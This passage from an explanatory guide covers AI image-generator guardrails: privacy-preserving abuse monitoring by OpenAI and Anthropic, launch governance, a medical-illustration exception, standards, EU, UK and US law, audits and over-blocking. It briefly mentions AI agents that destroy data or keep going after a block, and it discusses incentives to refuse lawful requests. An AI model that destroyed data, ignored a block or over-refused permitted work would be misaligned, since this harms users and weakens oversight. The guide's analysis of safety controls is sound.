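OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible CSAM so that its staff can review and report them. The system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

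The main privacy objection is that software still analyses confidential material and links separate conversations. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports that Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, considers the design feasible. But he points out that a system has to retain some information to detect behaviour over time, and that verifying the design is the hard part. A hospital would have to trust that the retained information reveals nothing about its patients.

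OpenAI replies that its staff cannot open the content, even after it is flagged, because they have no copy of the customer's keys. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by OpenAI engineer Tetali, argues that the right technology can improve both safety and privacy. Its examples include confidential computing, which processes data inside isolated hardware, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify what software is running there.

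Such proof would be much better than a promise, but customers need the technical details to evaluate it. The Next Web noted in August that outsiders could not check the central claim without the white paper OpenAI had promised for September. OpenAI began rolling out the system in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). In November it started testing another service, Private Inference, which is meant to hide customers' content from OpenAI even while a model processes it.

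The arrangement also makes the safety system harder to monitor. OpenAI's staff cannot read the conversations, so they cannot label a random sample and need customers' help to find out what the system misses. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* pointed out in August that OpenAI had given few details, including on how it would handle false positives. OpenAI has a separate alert for AI agents that may have done something unintended, such as destroying data. Under zero data retention, this alert omits the short reason that other customers receive. Even when the alert shows that OpenAI registered a block, the agent may not have stopped.

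Customers therefore have to do most of the investigating. A bank with its own security team can probably manage this, but a small firm may have nobody to do it, and a customer planning an attack has no reason to investigate. In that last case, OpenAI would have to act on the category and severity alone.

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retain all customer data from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days, and customers objected. In November, it released an early version of a system that lets business customers store the data in their own cloud accounts and hold the keys. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's software occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes at a time. The customer receives an alert with details of the conversations. Anthropic is also alerted but cannot access them. A company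 that uses either provider's system should decide in advance who will investigate these alerts, because the provider's staff cannot read the conversations unless the company shares them.

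## Responsibility, law and outside audit

A company that shares one guardrail service across many products has to decide who may change it, who may grant exceptions and who may stop a launch. EU regulators can now ask for evidence of how well the guardrails work, and American lawmakers have started turning to outside auditors.

### Who decides what

| Decision | Who makes it | What that person may not do |
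|---|---|---|
| Wording of a rule | Policy owner | Loosen a rule on severe violations to suit one product |
| Running and repairing the checks | Head of the guardrail service | Change what a rule means while fixing software |
| Accepting a launch's remaining risk | A senior executive who does not manage the product | Accept a result that breaks a limit for severe violations |
| Granting an exception | Policy owner, after written legal advice | Grant one without an expiry date |
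| Stopping a launch or switching off a feature | Policy owner, head of the service or person on call, each acting alone | Restart it alone |

These roles are only an example, and in a firm of ten people one person may hold several of them. Even there, the person who wants to launch the product should not be the one who accepts its remaining risk.

Remaining risk is the harm that will get through even when every check is working. In the earlier example of 10 million images a day, two good checks still missed about seven severe violations each day. One named executive, rather than a committee, should decide whether a product may launch with that risk, because each committee member can assume that someone else has studied the figures.

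One person can stop a launch, but two have to agree to restart it. A mistaken stop costs some sales, and the company can reverse it the next morning, but the company can't take back a woman's edited photograph once a launch has put it on thousands of phones.

### Why the launch team needs a second approver

The team that built a product knows it best and should assemble the evidence. But its members have usually committed to a deadline, and people who want to finish tend to read ambiguous test results as harmless.

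Suppose one launch in 20 has a serious fault that its team has talked itself into accepting. Over 40 launches, the chance that at least one such fault reaches users is 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). A second approver who catches nine in ten of these faults reduces the chance to 18% (1 − 0.995⁴⁰).

Requiring a second approver works only if that person judges the evidence independently. An approver who answers to the launch team's manager, or reads only the team's summary, will tend to repeat the team's mistakes, much as two guard models trained on the same labels tend to make the same errors.

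Product teams complain that outsiders who barely understand the risks delay launches. This complaint is fair for small changes, so a company can require the second approval only for new models, new kinds of content, new groups of users and any change to the checks for severe violations.

### An exception for anatomical images

Suppose the company also sells a tool that draws anatomical illustrations for medical schools, and the general check on sexual content keeps blocking its output. The product team asks the policy owner for a looser threshold.

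The team first has to show that it needs a looser threshold. Two doctors write 500 requests of the kind their students would make, such as a cross-section of the pelvis. The standard threshold blocks 140 of them (28%), and the looser one blocks 15 (3%). Testers then send 600 hostile prompts through the looser setting, including requests for pornography described as anatomy. No violating picture gets through, so the true rate of violating pictures for prompts like these is probably below 0.5% (3 ÷ 600).

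The policy owner agrees, with these limits:

- Only accounts that a medical school or hospital has verified can use the looser threshold.
- Users can't upload photographs, so nobody can supply a picture of a real person's body.
- The tool produces drawings of adults only.
- The rule on sexual images of real people and the checks for CSAM stay exactly as they are.

A children's hospital would find the third limit frustrating, because paediatric textbooks need pictures of children's bodies. The policy owner should still keep the limit, since a mistake could create illegal material and the hospital can license existing illustrations instead.

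The record of the exception might look like this:

```yaml
exception: 17
product: anatomy-illustrator
rule: sexual-content-2.3
threshold: {standard: 0.80, exception: 0.97}
accounts: verified-medical
photo_uploads: off
evidence: test-run-2026-11-18
requested_by: anatomy-product-lead
approved_by: head-of-image-policy
starts: 2026-12-07
expires: 2027-06-07
on_expiry: restore_standard
suspend_on: any_severe_violation
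```

When the exception expires, the software automatically restores the standard threshold. That could break the tool in the middle of a course, so the system should warn the product team a month ahead. To renew the exception, the team must submit six months of evidence from real use, including any violations and any accounts that turned out to be unrelated to medicine.

### What the management standards cover

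Companies often cite a management standard when customers ask about their guardrails. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI work. In practice, a company has to:

- define which products and activities the system covers;
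- assess their risks and their effects on people;
- choose controls, using the standard's own list as a reference, and justify any it leaves out;
- assign responsibilities and keep records;
- audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what went wrong.

An outside body can then certify the company. The auditor might ask to see the anatomy tool's exception record and proof that the approver had the authority to sign it.

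The certificate does not show what share of harmful pictures a filter catches. Two companies could measure recall of 95% and 60% and both hold certificates, if each had followed its own documented process for accepting the risk. A buyer should also check the scope stated on the certificate, because it may not include the product on sale.

The *Generative AI Profile* (2024) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) goes into more detail about particular harms. It covers twelve risks, including abusive sexual content and help with chemical and biological weapons, and suggests about 200 actions. These include filtering out CSAM and intimate images made without consent, and setting minimum performance thresholds for deciding whether to launch, which the company chooses itself. The profile is voluntary, and NIST does not certify anyone against it.

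Both documents are useful to a company that has never assigned these decisions, but neither can tell a customer whether the image editor works.

### Four sets of legal duties

The main laws on these harms apply to different organisations and at different stages, from building a model to removing a picture. The table summarises these laws as of December 2026.

| Law | Who it binds | What a guardrail must achieve | Highest penalty |
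|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on AI systems that make CSAM or intimate images without consent | Providers of AI systems, and organisations that use them for this purpose | Reliably prevent foreseeable misuse, and correct misuse that comes to light | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Model providers | No set result; providers of the most capable models must test for and reduce systemic risks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
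| UK Online Safety Act | Mainly search services and services where users share content | Reduce the risk of people encountering illegal content, and remove it swiftly | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| US Take It Down Act | People who publish intimate images without consent, and platforms for user content | Remove reported images within 48 hours | Prison for people who publish; civil penalties for platforms |

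Where the table gives two figures, the higher one is normally the limit.

### What the EU ban requires

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the EU's AI Act, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

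Under the Act, a company that sells an image editor under its own name is usually the editor's "provider", even if it rents or downloads the model inside. An organisation that uses the editor, such as an advertising agency, is a "deployer". A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses the editor for the purpose of making the banned material, so generating a nude by accident does not break it.

For a provider, the test has up to three steps:

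1. Is making this material the system's intended purpose? If so, the provider may not sell it. This catches ordinary nudification apps.
2. If not, is the material a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get without significant technical modification? An editor that accepts photographs of people would probably meet this description if its model can draw nudes.
3. If so, does the system have reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the result and correct misuse? If it doesn't, the provider may not sell it.

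A model's capability alone is not enough to break the law, as the law firm William Fry explains in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). Whether most image editors comply will depend on their safeguards.

The regulation's introductory text gives examples of safeguards that cover much of a guardrail pipeline, including cleaned training data, refusal training, checks on prompts, classifiers and channels for reporting abuse. According to the text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art, demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, and withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them.

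The law does not set an acceptable miss rate. The binding article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, which sounds stricter than the introductory text's reference to reducing its likelihood. A court can use introductory text to interpret an article, but not to override it. A company whose editor lets through 1% of hostile prompts therefore can't yet know whether that is good enough. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. Even if nobody changes a check that is adequate now, it could become inadequate as the state of the art advances.

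William Fry advises providers to prepare a written assessment of whether the system could foreseeably produce the material, evidence of the safeguards and their test results, and a process for acting on reports. The firm doubts that a provider could rely on its terms of use alone.

### Where the ban and a company's rule differ

The invented rule on sexual images of real people overlaps with the ban, but not completely.

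| Content | EU ban | The company's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic nude edit of a colleague's photograph, without consent | Covered | Refuse |
| Sexual recording in a real person's cloned voice, without consent | Covered | Not covered |
| Cartoon of a naked minister | Not covered, if cartoonish | Refuse |
| Realistic edit of a woman into a bikini | Not covered, if it reveals no intimate parts | Allow, unless the clothing is see-through or the pose sexual |
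| A patient's preview of her own breast surgery | Not covered, with her explicit consent | Refuse for now |

The gap on cloned voices could now put a product that generates speech in breach of the law. The bikini edit shows that obeying the law may not be enough. Many of the Grok pictures from January would probably fall outside the EU's ban, so a company that wants to prevent that kind of abuse has to write a stricter rule.

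The company is stricter than it needs to be about the patient's preview. If it builds a product for surgeons, the regulation calls for a way to collect each patient's consent and prove it later. The anatomy tool doesn't need this because it never depicts an identifiable person.

Consent cannot be obtained for CSAM. The regulation still allows adversarial testing to check that a system complies, but only where national law provides a defence.

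### How the EU enforces the ban

The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems made by the developer of their underlying general-purpose model, as well as those built into very large platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the rest. The AI Office would therefore probably supervise ChatGPT's image generator, while a national authority would supervise an image editor that a small company builds on another company's model.

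Under the European Union's regulation, the AI Office can order a company to give access to its systems, explain them and preserve its records. It can inspect offices and appoint independent auditors. If a company resists, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. A company that deleted its test results after every release would have little evidence to give inspectors.

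For small and medium-sized firms, the fine is limited to the lower of the two figures in the table. A firm in this category with a turnover of €40 million risks at most €2.8 million. A firm that has just outgrown the category, with a turnover of €60 million, risks up to €35 million, because the relief for slightly larger firms does not cover banned practices.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU despite the ban. The day before, the European Commission had asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps from spreading, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It sent these requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

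Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that the Digital Services Act can apply to an AI tool built into a covered platform, such as Grok, but may not cover a standalone nudification app. The AI Act does cover the app, although a regulator still has to find its operator and enforce a fine.

Open-weight models raise a harder problem, because their publishers cannot control what people do with them afterwards. In April, before lawmakers had settled the text, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that providers who take proper precautions should not be liable when someone else misuses or jailbreaks their systems. The final version goes some way towards this by excluding results that require significant technical modification and by making what counts as a reasonable repair depend partly on how the provider released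 the system. But it is unclear whether deleting one line of code that loads a filter counts as significant, so a publisher would be unwise to assume that it does.

### Duties on general-purpose models

The AI Act also has rules for companies that develop general-purpose models, whatever products those models end up in. A provider must document its model, give the companies that build on it the information they need, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers are exempt from some of the documentation requirements.

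The duties in the EU AI Act most relevant to guardrails apply only to models with systemic risk, a category meant to include the most capable ones. Providers of these models must test them with hostile prompts, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among these risks.

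A company that rents such a model should ask for the provider's documentation, but it can't treat the provider's compliance as its own. The provider may have carefully tested whether the model helps with pathogens but never tested the company's image editor.

### Britain and the United States

The UK's Online Safety Act requires services to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep people from encountering the worst kinds, and remove what they find. CSAM and intimate images shared without consent are both priorities. Ofcom can fine a service and ask a court to restrict access to it.

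These duties fit social networks better than private image generators. Ofcom has said that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it only interacts with its own user, does not search several websites and cannot generate pornography. Ministers announced plans early in 2026 to bring more chatbots within the duties on illegal content, so a company should check the current scope before relying on that gap. Makers of abusive tools can also face criminal charges. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) is guidance for police on new offences covering nudification tools.

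In the United States, the Take It Down Act (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of children. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have had to provide a way to report such images, remove them within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these platform requirements.

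The Act does not require a generator to refuse anything. Suppose the company's image editor shows each picture only to the person who asked for it. In the EU, the editor still needs safeguards against making the picture. In the United States, the 48-hour rule probably does not apply. If the company then adds a public gallery, it will probably take on the British duties on shared content, and the American rule may apply too, even though the model and its guardrails have not changed. Engineers see a gallery as a minor feature, so the launch checklist should require legal review of anything that lets users share pictures.

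A shared pipeline can meet most of these duties together by blocking severe violations when users attempt them, keeping the evidence, and running a single urgent removal process across all products.

### Outside audit

Illinois SB 315 provides for outside audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 for a public register of AI auditors. A register helps a customer identify an auditor, but enrolling doesn't prove that the auditor knows how to test an image filter.

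The federal government has relied on promises instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Companies may still keep their word because breaking a promise made at the White House would be embarrassing if anyone found out.

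By reading policies and interviewing managers, an auditor can establish that a company has a guardrail, but the auditor needs much more than that to judge whether the guardrail works.

| Evidence | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Model providers' invoices, network records and the gateway's own counts | Whether any traffic avoids the checks |
| Test accounts on every app and interface | Whether the checks work where users meet them |
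| Results for the same prompts with and without the guardrail | How much harm the guardrail prevents |
| Random samples of allowed and blocked traffic | Missed violations and over-refusal |
| Every exception, with its evidence and expiry date | Whether the company obeys its own limits |
| Reports of harm, with times | How long users were exposed before a temporary block |

The auditor should write some of the tests and keep them secret until the audit. The tests also need to include enough prompts. Suppose the company promises that fewer than 1% of hostile prompts will produce a prohibited image, and the auditor sees 8 failures in 1,000 attempts. The observed rate is 0.8%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.3% and 1.6%, so the auditor cannot confirm the promise. If the observed rate stayed at 0.8%, confirming the promise would take about 7,600 prompts.

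Auditors can't lawfully examine CSAM themselves, and they need customers' permission to read conversations that only the customers can decrypt. A public audit report should leave out the prompts that got past the guardrails.

As in financial audits, an auditor whom the company pays and can replace has a reason to be lenient. Auditors whom the AI Office appoints don't depend on the company for their next job, so they are better placed to report bad findings. But there may be few of them, and the Office will probably send them only to companies it already suspects.

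### Paperwork and over-blocking

Critics of such rules argue that inspectors find it easier to count documents than missed violations. A company can therefore satisfy the rules by hiring people to write risk assessments without improving its filter. Large firms can afford this, but small ones may pay for the paperwork with money they needed for testing.

This criticism is largely right about ISO/IEC 42001 but much weaker against the EU ban, which requires safeguards to demonstrably work. Some paperwork is unavoidable, because nobody outside the company can check a miss rate without records of the prompts, settings and results. Regulators can discourage useless paperwork by asking for test figures with their sample sizes and rerunning a few of the tests.

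The worry about over-blocking is more serious. Under these laws, a regulator can fine a company for inadequate safeguards but will rarely fine it for refusing a lawful picture. In the earlier rule for setting thresholds, counting a miss as 1,000 times worse than a false alarm gave a threshold of about 0.1%. If fear of a fine raises that ratio to 100,000, the threshold falls to about 0.001%. This is the base rate in the earlier example, so the company would do about as well to block every picture without checking it.

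The EU's drafters anticipated some of this. The ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, and it permits medical and other uses with explicit consent. Because the duty is to take "reasonable and adequate" measures, a single missed picture is not automatically an offence. A company that understood the law would have little reason to block swimwear adverts or anatomical drawings, but its lawyers may be unwilling to take that risk before the Commission finishes its guidelines.

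The Take It Down Act offers less protection against excessive removal. A platform has 48 hours to act, is not liable for removing a lawful picture in good faith, and does not have to offer the person who posted it an appeal. The easiest way to comply is therefore to remove everything reported. Speed matters a great deal to real victims, and a wrongly removed picture can usually be restored. But the Act would be fairer if it required platforms to offer an appeal after removal, which would not delay the removal itself.

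Regulators could reduce the incentive to over-block by requiring every company that reports its miss rate to also report over-refusal for the same release. A company could still block a great deal, but the regulator and its auditors would see how many harmless requests it was refusing.
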